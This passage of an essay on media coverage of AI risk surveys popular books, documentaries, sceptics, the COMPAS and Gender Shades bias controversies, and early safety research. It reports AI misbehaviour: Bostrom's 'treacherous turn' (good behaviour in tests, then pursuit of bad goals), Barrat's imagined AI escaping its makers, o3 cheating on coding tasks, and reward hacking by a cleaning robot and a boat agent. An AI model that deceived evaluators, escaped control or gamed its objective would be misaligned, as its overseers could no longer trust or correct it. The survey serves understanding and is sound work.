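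Joy's remedy was "relinquishment", which meant giving up certain technologies and even some kinds of knowledge. He pointed out that the United States had abandoned biological weapons on its own initiative, before treaties banned biological and chemical weapons. He admitted that robotics would be harder to give up, because companies rather than governments were developing it, and inspectors would need access to commercial secrets. The philosopher Max More answered within weeks in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), calling the proposal unrealistic and accusing Joy of ignoring earlier work.

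Kurzweil also rejected relinquishment. In his question-and-answer guide to *The Singularity Is Near*, published in 2005, he argued that it would deprive people of great benefits and drive research underground, away from the responsible scientists who could develop defences. He expected AI to reach human level by the end of the 2020s and predicted that the Singularity, when unaided people could no longer follow technical progress, would come in 2045. By then he expected people to have merged with their machines and to live indefinitely.

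The guide is much less thorough about what to do if AI goes wrong. When asked what would protect people from a "pathological" AI, Kurzweil answered that it would have to be "a yet more intelligent AI". The questioner compared this to a tower of turtles, each standing on another.

In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2005) noted that the book's section on dangers covered genetic engineering and tiny robots but not AI. Later, Kurzweil argued that AI would be embedded in people's bodies and brains and so would reflect their values "because it will be us". Hibbard asked who "us" meant, and expected it to be the rich and powerful at first. Kurzweil also wrote that no purely technical strategy could work, since a greater intelligence would always get around measures designed by a lesser one. Hibbard replied that designers could try to build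 one that did not want to get around them. This is the basic idea of alignment research, and millions of readers could have learned it from Kurzweil's book if he had taken it seriously.

Despite their disagreements, Kurzweil agreed with Joy that some knowledge should be relinquished. In October 2005 they wrote together in the New York Times against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus.

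### Machines with the wrong goals

Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013) focused on the danger from an AI's goals, whereas earlier accounts had focused on replication. Barrat, a documentary film-maker, opens with an imaginary AI called the Busy Child, which improves itself on a supercomputer and then looks for a way to escape when its makers disconnect it from the internet. He explains its behaviour with Omohundro's drives, so the book gave general readers an early account of instrumental convergence, mostly without the resentful robots seen in films. Barrat called for scientists to agree on guidelines and for components that would shut down by default.

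Peter (2014), an investor who reviewed Barrat's book on his blog, thought Barrat was "insufficiently curious" about why many AI experts disagreed with him, and too ready to dismiss critics as unable to think clearly. The complaint is fair, because a reader of the book would understand why Yudkowsky and Omohundro were worried, but would be surprised to learn that most of the researchers on the AAAI's 2009 panel were not worried.

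*Superintelligence* became much better known, although it is a harder book. Bostrom begins by comparing people with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on themselves. People have the advantage of building the machine that might surpass them, but he thought they would probably get only one chance to do it properly. A machine with bad goals might behave well while it was weak, because its makers would change it if it misbehaved. It would then act on its goals only when they could no longer stop it. Bostrom called this the "treacherous turn". The idea adds an important point to Wiener's argument, because it means that good test results would provide little reassurance.

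*Life 3.0* (2017), by Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, is more accessible. It opens with a story about a secret team whose AI earns money on Amazon Mechanical Turk, makes successful films and eventually takes over the world on the team's behalf. The AI does what its owners want, so the danger in the story is that a few people hold too much power. Later chapters cover machines with the wrong goals, and Tegmark uses a heat-seeking missile to show that a machine can pursue a goal without consciousness or feelings. I. J. Good had used homing missiles for much the same purpose in 1962.

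Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) blames the risk from superintelligence on the usual way of building AI, in which designers give a machine a fixed objective to pursue. He proposes machines that try to satisfy human preferences but are uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do.

| Work | Main danger | How it arises | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy (2000) | Extinction, or replacement by robots | Self-replication, dependence and competition | Give up the most dangerous research |
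| Kurzweil (2005) | Mostly engineered viruses and tiny machines | Terrorism or accident | Build defences faster than threats |
| Barrat (2013) | A machine that takes what people need | Self-improvement plus instrumental convergence | Agree on guidelines and build in safeguards |
| Bostrom (2014) | A superintelligence with the wrong goals | A fast gain in power, perhaps after good behaviour in tests | Solve the control problem first |
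| Tegmark (2017) | Wrong goals, or a few people with too much power | Competence in pursuit of an objective | Fund safety research and decide what future people want |
| Russell (2019) | A machine certain of a mistaken objective | The standard way of designing AI | Make machines uncertain about what people want |

### What readers learned about the research

Joy did not mention technical research on controlling AI, but almost none existed in 2000. Kurzweil had less reason to leave it out, since Yudkowsky and Hibbard had both published proposals by 2005. Barrat described the researchers' fears in much more detail than their work.

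Bostrom was the first of the six to survey possible solutions in detail. He divided them into ways of limiting what a machine can do, such as confinement, and ways of shaping its goals, and explained how each could fail. His account was accurate for 2014. But he wrote mostly about how designers might specify a good goal and give it to a machine, and said little about how a neural network might pick up a different goal during ordinary training.

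Tegmark reduced the problem to three parts: getting a machine to learn people's goals, to adopt them, and to keep them as it becomes more intelligent. The simplification is useful because Samuel, Brooks and other critics often assumed that a machine that understood a goal would also share it. Tegmark also explained more ordinary safety work, such as checking that software meets its specification. The book is less reliable on how well the field was doing, because he was partly describing his own institute's achievements, including the grants it awarded in 2015.

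Russell went into the most mathematical detail. He had co-written the paper on the off-switch game, and in his version a robot, Robbie, decides whether to book a hotel for its owner, Harriet. The hotel's value to her could be anything from −40 to +60, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average, while letting Harriet decide is worth 18, because she will reject the hotel whenever its value is negative. The example is correct and easy to follow, though Russell was more hopeful about his own approach than Soares and colleagues had been about similar ideas.

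Russell also described how the press covered a remark he made at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2015. Someone asked him when superintelligent AI might arrive. He stressed that the discussion was off the record and said it would probably be within his children's lifetime. Within hours, the Daily Telegraph published a story about "sociopathic" robots that could overrun the human race within a generation, illustrated with a picture of the Terminator.

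Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) soon gave general readers a much fuller history of the research.

### The documentaries

Barry Ptolemy's *Transcendent Man* (2009) follows Kurzweil on his lecture tours and shows the boxes of his late father's papers, which he keeps in the hope of recreating him. The film explains exponential growth in computing well enough, but it doesn't explain how a machine might come to harm people. Its most pessimistic speaker, the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, predicts that billions will die in a war between people who want to build godlike machines and people who want to stop them, a war that would not require the machines themselves to fight.

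Werner Herzog's *Lo and Behold* (2016) is mainly about the internet, and its robots are endearing. They include a team of small football players whose designer at Carnegie Mellon University has a favourite. But in the film, Elon Musk gives one of the best explanations of alignment in any documentary of the period. He says the biggest risk is that AI will follow badly chosen goals, not that it will develop a will of its own. In his example, an AI told only to maximise the value of an investment fund's portfolio could buy shares in defence companies, bet against consumer companies and start a war. Two years earlier, he had described the risk differently, as summoning a demon.

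*Slaughterbots* (2017), a short film that Russell made with the Future of Life Institute, is mostly drama, with almost none of the usual interviews. A fictional executive shows an audience a drone that fits in his palm, recognises faces and carries a small explosive charge. Realistic news reports then show swarms of these drones killing politicians and students. Russell appears at the end to say that the necessary technologies already exist. The danger clearly comes from people misusing the drones, which never disobey. The military analyst Paul Scharre objected that the film ignored possible defences and gave no reason why governments would let terrorists obtain such weapons in bulk. Russell and several colleagues published a reply.

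Chris Paine's *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018) covers surgery, lost jobs, political manipulation and autonomous weapons as well as superintelligence. Musk paid to make it free to watch for a weekend. Its speakers include Kurzweil, Russell and Jonathan Nolan, a co-creator of the television series *Westworld*, and Paine illustrates the interviews with science fiction and real robots. Musk gives a version of Hawking's anthill argument, with a road instead of a dam, which shows how harm can occur without malice. He also warns of an "immortal dictator", an AI that people could never outlive. This is a different idea, because a dictator wants to rule, but the film presents the two so quickly that viewers could easily take them for one.

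Tonje Hessen Schei's *iHuman* (2019) is darker in tone, with abstract computer animation of a growing artificial mind. Much of the film is about surveillance, including China's treatment of the Uyghurs, and the power of technology companies. Ilya Sutskever, who was then building AI systems as chief scientist of OpenAI, makes the argument about superintelligence with a version of the anthill analogy. He does not expect AI to hate people, but he compares the situation to people building a highway between two cities without asking animals for permission.

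This argument is easier to film than Good's. A director can show an ant or a road in a few seconds, but Good's premise about the rate of diminishing returns is very hard to film. Viewers of all five films would have learned that intelligent machines might harm people without malice, but very little about why researchers expected this or what anyone was doing to prevent it.

### The sceptics

In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu, said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought both problems were too distant to work on usefully. Russell answered in *Human Compatible* that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Ng's comparison holds only if powerful AI is far away, or if people will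 have time to solve the problem once powerful AI is close.

Nobody could reliably predict when superintelligence would arrive. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) found that predictions of when AI would arrive varied widely, with no visible difference between experts and non-experts. This counts equally against Kurzweil's confident dates and against confidence that the problem could wait.

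The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) listed the mistakes that he thought lay behind both the hopes and the fears about AI. He called one imagining magic. If somebody gave Isaac Newton an iPhone, Newton would not understand how it worked, so he would not know its limits. He might expect it to run forever without charging, or to turn lead into gold. Brooks complained that people talked about future AI in the same way. When he doubted that it would be dangerous, they told him he did not understand how powerful it would be, a reply he considered a statement of faith.

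This is a good objection to many of the wilder claims, such as Kurzweil's suggestion that machine intelligence might spread through the universe within a couple of centuries if wormholes allow it. It is weaker against Bostrom's general argument, which requires only that a machine be better than people at planning. Similarly, a chess beginner has good reason to expect a grandmaster to win, even if he cannot say which move will beat him.

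Brooks also thought the paperclip story incoherent. He argued that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing people. But a machine can understand that people object without having any goal that makes it stop. In one small example, OpenAI's o3 model cheated on programming tasks even though it knew that users did not want it to. Brooks himself gave a harmless example of a misspecified objective when he conceded that "poorly designed evaluation functions" lead websites to advertise flights to a city to someone who has just bought a ticket there.

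Other sceptics thought the machines were too stupid to take over. In *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019), Melanie Mitchell stressed how brittle they were. A program that had learned to play the video game Breakout extremely well could fail if somebody moved the paddle up by a few pixels. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis made a similar case in *Rebooting AI* (2019). They worried less about a takeover than about people trusting unreliable systems with important jobs, and they argued that machines needed common sense to be safe as well as useful.

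These authors had strong evidence that AI was brittle, and this made their accounts of the AI of 2019 more reliable than Kurzweil's. A brittle machine is not superintelligent, so the evidence was a reason to think that superintelligence was some way off, but not that people would be able to control it.

### Apocalyptic religion

Some critics have compared the genre to religion. The religious studies scholar Robert Geraci argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that Moravec, Kurzweil and similar authors had reproduced the structure of Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In both, people feel trapped in a corrupt world, expect a sudden transformation, and hope to enter a perfect new world in perfected bodies, though the AI version replaces resurrected flesh with silicon. The anthropologist Beth Singler, who has studied the hopes and fears of people who discuss AI online, treats visions of both doom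 and salvation as apocalyptic. Brooks more bluntly called belief in the Singularity "techno religion".

The comparison fits Kurzweil well. He predicts eternal life, hopes to see his dead father again and gives a date for the Singularity. In his guide to *The Singularity Is Near*, he describes evolution as a spiritual process that moves ever closer to God. At the end of *Transcendent Man*, he considers whether God exists and answers, "Not yet." Even Vinge dreamed of a universe "filled with benevolent gods", though he doubted people could achieve it.

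The label "apocalyptic" fits Bostrom and Russell much less well. They describe a possible catastrophe, but they don't promise that believers will survive it, and they think research might prevent it. If describing a possible catastrophe were enough, a warning about nuclear war or an asteroid would also be apocalyptic.

The argument can resemble a religious idea and still be true, since whether successive machines bring shrinking gains depends on facts about computers. But the comparison does affect how much weight to give the believers' confidence. Someone who badly wants to live forever has a motive to expect the necessary technology within his own lifetime, so his expectation is weaker evidence that it will arrive. The same caution applies to a sceptic whose career or company would suffer if the danger were real.

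In *Life, but not as we know it*, Goode (2018) is more sympathetic to the genre. He accepts that much of the popular discussion is sensational and misleading, but argues that people need "evocative stories" to interest them in a subject as technical and remote as future AI, and that these stories could then lead them into a more critical debate. This seems reasonable for *Life 3.0*, which follows its opening story with several chapters of explanation, but a trailer or headline gives people only the story.

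### The forecasts in late 2026

As of December 2026, Good's ultraintelligent machine, which would far surpass people at every intellectual task, does not yet exist. But AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, does a growing share of their research and has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The window of 2005 to 2030 that Vinge gave in 1993 and Kurzweil's expectation of human-level AI by the end of the 2020s both look far more reasonable now than when they were published.

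Kurzweil's reasoning has proved less accurate than his date. He expected scientists to model the whole human brain effectively by the mid-2020s and engineers to borrow its methods. Scientists have not modelled the whole brain, and present systems learned mainly from enormous amounts of text and from practice. He also expected tiny robots to patrol people's bloodstreams, which they do not. He was nearly right that supercomputers would reach 10 quadrillion calculations per second around 2010, since Japan's K computer did so in 2011. But he also expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by 2020. A leading graphics card launched that year at $699 managed about 30 trillion ordinary calculations per second, some 300 times fewer.

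Kurzweil claimed, as part of his general law of progress, that the 20th century's achievements were worth 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000, and that people would match them in 14 years and then again in seven. The historian Michael Bess points out in Appendix L to one of his books that this pattern quickly becomes absurd if it continues. The intervals of 14, seven, three and a half years and so on add up to 28, so progress would become infinite in 2028.

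The sceptics' record is mixed too. Brooks was right about brain simulation. In 2017 researchers had known the wiring of a worm's 302 neurons for about thirty years, but a project to simulate the worm was not yet half finished. But he also argued that self-improving AI was remote because no program could understand a page of code as well as a student after a month of lessons. Within a few years, AI could do this better than such a student. Now that AI helps to build its successors, researchers can start to measure whether the gains shrink from one generation to the next.

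## The biased algorithm

From about 2015, journalists and authors developed a new frame around software that courts, police forces and welfare offices already used, while readers of *Superintelligence* argued about a machine that nobody had built. The new frame did not depend on a machine rebelling or carrying out a careless wish. In Entman's terms, the problem is that software is harming people now, some groups much more than others. The cause is an institution that relies on the software and won't let outsiders inspect it. The moral judgement is that this is discrimination, and the remedy is disclosure, regulation or a ban. The spread of this frame fits the sharp rise in ethics coverage that Chuan and colleagues found in 2018.

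### Google Photos

On 28 June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old web developer, was looking through his pictures in Google's new Photos app, which sorted them automatically by subject. The app had correctly recognised his brother's graduation but had labelled pictures of Alciné and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". He complained on Twitter, and Google told AFP that it was "appalled and genuinely sorry" (*Google apologises after photo app tags black couple as 'gorillas'*, 2015).

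The headline of BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* (2015) treated the app's labelling of Black people as "gorillas" as a mistake. WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015) called the label a "racist slur", a phrase that normally implies intent. According to ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* (2015), Google executive Yonatan Zunger said the app had also labelled people of all races as dogs. This was a weak defence, because racists have long compared Black people to apes, and no similar history makes "dog" as insulting to everyone else.

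Stuart Russell later used the incident in *Human Compatible* as an example of a badly chosen objective. He thought Google had probably trained the software as if every mistake were equally bad, so that calling a person a gorilla counted as no worse than confusing two breeds of terrier. Few of the original reports explained the error this way. Google's repair was crude, and in 2018 Wired found that the app no longer applied the label "gorilla" even to photos of gorillas.

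### The data behind "Machine Bias"

The most influential story of this kind was *Machine Bias*, which the non-profit news organisation ProPublica published on 23 May 2016. It was about COMPAS, a program that scored criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they were to commit another crime. The scores came from 137 questions, which defendants answered or officials filled in from criminal records. None was about race, but some were about things that can be correlated with it, such as whether a parent had ever been in prison. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, kept the exact calculation secret.

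The story opens with two people arrested for petty theft in Florida. Brisha Borden, who is Black and was 18, had taken a child's bicycle and had a juvenile record. Vernon Prater, who is white and was 41, had shoplifted tools and had served five years for armed robbery. COMPAS gave Borden a risk score of 8 and Prater a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, while Prater was in prison for another theft. ProPublica chose this pair from thousands of cases, and its data also included 349 white defendants whom COMPAS had wrongly labelled as higher risk.

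The statistics were stronger evidence. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters used a public records request to get the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept the people whom the county had scored before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to later criminal records. In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75 percent of the matches were wrong. They counted a defendant as a reoffender if police arrested that person for a new offence within two years, and they treated scores of 5 and above as "higher risk". These were the results:

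| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years (base rate) | 1,901 of 3,696 (51.4%) | 966 of 2,454 (39.4%) |
| Labelled higher risk but not rearrested (false positive rate) | 805 of 1,795 (44.9%) | 349 of 1,488 (23.5%) |
| Labelled low risk but rearrested (false negative rate) | 532 of 1,901 (28.0%) | 461 of 966 (47.7%) |
| Rearrested, among those labelled higher risk (predictive value) | 1,369 of 2,174 (63.0%) | 505 of 854 (59.1%) |

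ProPublica based its argument on the middle two rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as similar white defendants to be labeled higher risk, and white defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than similar Black defendants to be labeled low risk.

Broward County used the scores only to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's most serious individual cases came from Wisconsin, where judges saw the scores at sentencing. Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, and the prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in the county jail. The judge saw his scores, rejected the deal and gave him two years in state prison. After an appeal, the judge reduced the sentence to 18 months and said he would probably have given that originally without COMPAS. It is unusual for a judge to estimate how much a score added to a sentence. But Zilly's case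 does not show racial bias, and the Florida figures do not measure how the scores affected sentences.

### The developer's reply

Northpointe replied by citing the last row of the table. About the same proportion of Black and white defendants with a higher-risk label were later rearrested, so a judge could interpret the label the same way for everyone. Rates were also similar among defendants with the same score. In *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016) reported in the Washington Post that 60 percent of white defendants and 61 percent of Black defendants who scored 7 reoffended.

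The criminal justice researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp went further in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They accused ProPublica of ignoring the established tests for bias and of using a pretrial sample to judge a tool designed for people on probation. The second complaint is fair, though it applies equally to Broward County, which used the tool on pretrial defendants. They also objected that ProPublica had grouped medium scores with high ones, but ProPublica had repeated its analysis with only the high scores and found an even larger gap in false positives.

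ProPublica had one argument that did not depend on raw error rates. In a statistical model that held age, sex, criminal record and later rearrest constant, Black defendants were still 45 percent more likely to get a higher score. The gap could be a sign of bias, but it could also reflect answers about jobs, schooling or friends, which COMPAS used and ProPublica's model did not include.

### Why a score cannot be fair in both ways

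Each side had correct figures, and several groups of researchers soon proved that the two kinds of fairness conflict. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 people in one group will reoffend, and 400 of the 1,000 in another. A score flags 60 percent of the reoffenders in each group, and 60 percent of the people it flags in each group reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
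|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 400 |
| Reoffenders flagged (60%) | 300 | 240 |
| Others flagged, so that 60% of flags are right | 200 | 160 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 200 ÷ 500 = 40% | 160 ÷ 600 = 27% |

The score works equally well for both groups in two respects, but an innocent person is much more likely to be flagged in group A. Group A has more reoffenders to catch, so at the same predictive value it also has more mistaken flags, and these fall on fewer innocent people.

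Any fix for this disparity would make the score worse in another way. If the score flagged 240 innocent people in group B, raising the share of innocent people flagged there to 40 percent, only half of its flags in that group would be correct. If it flagged only 133 innocent people in group A, it could flag just 200 reoffenders there without lowering its predictive value, and would miss 60 percent of the group's reoffenders instead of 40 percent.

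Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put the relationship into one equation:

FPR = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, PPV is the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different p, their FPR must also differ. The only useful exception is a score that never wrongly flags anyone.

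The equation also shows how much of the gap ProPublica found was unavoidable. If COMPAS had had the same predictive value (59.1 percent) and false negative rate (47.7 percent) for Black defendants as for white ones, the false positive rate at the Black defendants' base rate would have been about 1.06 × 0.69 × 0.52, or 38 percent. That is below the actual 44.9 percent but well above the 23.5 percent for white defendants. Chouldechova calculated that to lower it to the white rate at the same predictive value, COMPAS would have had to miss around 70 percent of the Black defendants who were later rearrested.

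Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores with many levels. They set three conditions: a given score must mean the same probability of reoffending in each group, the average score of reoffenders must be the same in each group, and the average score of non-reoffenders must be the same in each group. All three can hold only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or prediction is perfect. The proof doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so it applies to a judge's private estimates as much as to software.

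### What remained of the story's claim

ProPublica's subheading said that the software was "biased against blacks". The unequal error rates alone cannot establish this, because any equally predictive score would have produced a gap of the same kind. They do show that a county using such scores to jail people will jail more innocent people from the group with the higher arrest rate, whatever the developer intended. The story would have been more accurate if it had said this and left open whether the formula itself was unfair.

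Northpointe's defence was also incomplete, because it relied on arrest data. Police solve fewer than half of violent crimes and about a fifth of property crimes, according to the FBI figures that Chouldechova cites. If they arrest Black people more often than white people for the same conduct, a score can predict arrests equally well for both groups and still exaggerate the danger from Black defendants. Corbett-Davies and colleagues concluded that COMPAS might be biased but that nobody could tell while Northpointe kept the details secret.

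ProPublica took the new research as support. Its follow-up, *Bias in criminal risk scores is mathematically inevitable researchers say*, reported the proofs clearly enough, but said that the formula had been written in a way that guaranteed the disparity, as though a different formula could have avoided every such conflict. It also wrongly said that white defendants labelled low risk were far more likely to face new charges than Black defendants with comparably low scores. In ProPublica's own data, 29 percent of the white defendants labelled low risk were rearrested, against 35 percent of the Black ones. The follow-up had confused the share of reoffenders who had low scores with the share of people with low scores who reoffended. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Bias in criminal risk scores is mathematically inevitable, researchers say* (2017) repeated the error while telling lawyers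 that the research supported a challenge to COMPAS.

Other outlets had been less careful. On the day the story appeared, SiliconANGLE's *Judges use biased, racist software to determine re-offending risk* (2016) called the software racist in its headline. Gawker's *This Program That Judges Use to Predict Future Crimes Seems Racist as Hell* wrote that the program seemed "to have a thing against black people", attributing a motive to it as older headlines had done with robots. Better explanations came later. Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) described both standards of fairness and explained that no score could meet both.

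The story changed research more than it changed the courts. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) credits it with helping to propel the study of algorithmic fairness, partly because ProPublica had published its data. The same paper found that ProPublica had mishandled people with less than two years of records, removing them if they had no new arrest but keeping them if they had one. This raised the overall rearrest rate from about 36 to 45 percent but hardly affected the two error rates. Broward County kept using COMPAS as before. Eric Loomis challenged the use of his COMPAS score at sentencing, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in July 2016 and the US Supreme Court declined to hear his case the following year, as Criminal Legal News' *Study Indicates Racial Bias Skews Criminality Risk Assessment Tool* reported.

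### "Gender Shades" and "Coded Bias"

Face-analysis software gave popular media a simpler example of a biased algorithm. Joy Buolamwini, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was building a mirror that would project other faces onto her own. The software could not detect her face until she put on a white mask. Kendall retells this story for the Sundance film festival in *Now Streaming*.

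For *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They classified the faces by skin type, using a scale that dermatologists had developed, and ran them through three companies' programs for telling men from women. The programs gave the wrong answer for these shares of each group:

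| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Overall, the programs were right for 88 to 94 percent of faces, so a company that reported only its average could have made a product that worked poorly for darker-skinned women look respectable. The African photographs varied more in quality than the European ones, but the pattern also held among the South African members alone, whose pictures were consistent and whose skin types varied widely. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that skin colour might matter in itself, or might be associated with face shapes or styles that were rare in the training photographs.

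This is better evidence of a defect than the COMPAS figures, because each photograph had a known answer and the programs' almost perfect results for lighter-skinned men showed that high accuracy was possible. Improving the results for one group need not worsen them for another, since the conflict between kinds of fairness disappears as predictions approach perfect accuracy.

Shalini Kantayya's documentary *Coded Bias*, which premiered at Sundance in January 2020, follows Buolamwini from the mask to her testimony before Congress. Kantayya's working title was "Racist Robots". In PBS's *"Coded Bias" Explores Blurring of Real and Imagined Artificial Intelligence* (2021), she complained that people too often saw AI as distant science fiction. Her complaint was an early form of the dispute over whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms. She still borrowed the look of science fiction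 to give viewers something to see, because the calculations she was describing were invisible.

The scene that stayed with her most shows police searching a 14-year-old boy in school uniform after a face recognition camera had wrongly matched him to a suspect. "Gender Shades" tested how well programs guessed a person's sex, not how well they identified people, so its 35 percent error rate does not apply to police cameras, though a viewer could easily think it does. Separate evidence about identification came in December 2019, when the US standards agency NIST reported that many programs falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, while some of the most accurate programs showed little difference.

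The film makes two arguments that call for different remedies. The first is that face recognition is unfair because it makes more mistakes with Black people, which companies should fix by collecting more varied photographs. The second is that it threatens liberty even when it works. More varied photographs will make that threat worse, since the police will be able to track Black people as reliably as everybody else. Buolamwini's conclusion in the film, "we need laws", can cover both problems, but a law that only sets a standard of accuracy would address just the first.

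### Three books about institutions

Kantayya got the idea for her film partly from *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. The day after ProPublica's story came out, O'Neil had praised it on her blog, mathbabe, in *ProPublica report recidivism risk models are racist* (2016). Her book gives three signs of a harmful model: people cannot see how it works, it does damage, and it operates on a large scale. One example is Sarah Wysocki, a teacher in Washington whom parents and her principal admired. She lost her job because a formula based on her pupils' test scores rated her badly. Wysocki suspected that teachers at the pupils' previous schools had inflated the pupils' scores, which would have made a normal year in her class look like a decline.

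O'Neil also described how a risk score can help cause the outcome it predicts. A high score may lead to a longer sentence, which makes it harder to find a job after release and so makes another crime more likely. If the person is arrested again, the arrest counts as a correct prediction.

Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018) is about search engines. Noble had searched Google for "black girls" and found pornography among the top results. She argued that a company selling advertising should not be treated as a neutral public library. Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* (2018) is about poor Americans who depend on public services. In Indiana, a privately run system for processing benefits rejected people for "failure to cooperate" when a form was missing or contained a mistake. The state refused about a million applications in three years.

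The argument Noble and Eubanks made didn't depend on sophisticated AI. The Indiana system had little in common with machine learning, and a cruel rule on paper could have had much the same effect. The books are therefore reliable on institutions but less useful on AI. They were also much clearer about who was responsible than most newspaper stories. Most of the risk stories in Brantner and Saurwein's Austrian sample didn't mention who was responsible.

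### What bias and alignment have in common

Eubanks's best example for comparison with alignment research is a program in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that scored families for the risk of child abuse. The county could not measure abuse directly, so the program predicted whether somebody would report the family again and whether officials would later take the child away. A neighbour with a grudge can make repeated reports, so a family could score badly without having harmed a child.

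COMPAS predicted arrests because nobody can observe every crime. Wiener's bottle factory also used a measurable quantity in place of what the owner wanted. Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) was the popular book that connected biased algorithms with machines that pursue the wrong goal. Its introduction places COMPAS beside the boat that circled a lagoon for points and a language program that completed analogies with sexist stereotypes. The book then moves from bias and secrecy to machines that learn from rewards, and then to attempts to make machines learn what people want by watching them. Christian had interviewed researchers on both subjects, and he presented them as approaching the same problem from different directions.

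The comparison is persuasive about proxies, but the two cases differ as machines improve. The boat agent's training rewarded every trick that raised its score, whereas COMPAS did not search for ways to cause arrests. A more capable agent may exploit a bad score more thoroughly, while a better face classifier will usually make fewer mistakes. Better software can still make a biased proxy worse if it learns to predict the habits of the police more exactly.

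Writers on bias also assigned responsibility differently. They named a company that sold a tool, a county that bought it or a judge who relied on it, and asked for public records, appeals and laws. These remedies could work at once, because the institutions and the victims already existed. Alignment researchers worried mostly about later, more capable systems. They thought even a well-meaning company might fail, since nobody knew how to specify a good objective or check that a machine had learned it. A court order to publish the formula would have helped Loomis, but it would do much less for someone trying to understand a neural network with billions of parameters.

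Alignment researchers often wrote about what "people" want as if people wanted one thing. The fairness proofs show that this can hide the hardest part of the problem, which is choosing between conflicting interests. A defendant who will not reoffend has reason to care about false positives, while a judge wants a score that means the same for everyone, and engineering cannot satisfy both when base rates differ between groups. Writers on bias were right to ask who makes that choice.

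Christian's fairness chapters gave general readers the mathematics that ProPublica's first story had lacked. On LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, *No nonsense version of the "racial algorithm bias"* also tried to explain the mathematics briefly, and complained that people too often quoted the COMPAS scandal out of context.

### Liberal and conservative outlets

Concern about bias also seems to have divided the American press along political lines. *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Yi, Goenka and Pandelaere, 2023) analysed 7,840 articles and found that liberal-leaning outlets, including the New York Times and the Washington Post, were more negative about AI than conservative-leaning ones, including the Wall Street Journal and the New York Post. The articles dated from May 2019 to May 2021, according to Virginia Tech's *How certain media talks about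 artificial intelligence* (2023). A program scored each article's tone by subtracting the percentage of negative emotional words from the percentage of positive ones.

Yi and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to test whether concern about AI magnifying social bias could account for the difference. They checked whether one group of outlets wrote more about this concern and whether articles about it were more negative. Both were true, and they concluded that concern about bias drove the partisan gap. Coverage also became more negative after May 2020, when a police officer's murder of George Floyd made racial injustice a dominant subject in the news.

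Concern about bias may well have contributed to the gap, but the test cannot establish how much. An article about discrimination has to use words such as "unfair" and "racist", so it will get a negative score even if its author likes AI. The Wall Street Journal is also a business newspaper, and it stood out for its favourable coverage in Vicsek and colleagues' study too. Some of the apparent political difference may therefore be a difference between business reporting and general news. The comparison before and after Floyd's death has a similar problem. The mood had changed, but reporters also had new events to cover, because IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all stopped or limited sales of face recognition to the police in June 2020.

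## How far the press reported technical safety research

Journalists investigating biased algorithms could interview victims, request public records and question companies, but alignment research offered them few such opportunities. Between 2014 and 2020, alignment researchers mostly published proofs, thought experiments and small demonstrations in video games. Technology reporters still covered some of this work, often quite accurately, but many of their headlines either referred to a robot uprising or joked that nobody was discussing one.

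Researchers who analysed AI news counted subjects, risks and tone, not reports on particular papers. Individual articles can therefore show how journalists explained a piece of research, but not how often they covered such research or how many people read about it.

### The office cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, from June 2016, lists five ways in which a system could cause an accident. Amodei and colleagues illustrated each one with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

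| Problem | What the robot might do | Source of the trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it | The objective mentions only cleaning |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess | A trick satisfies the objective |
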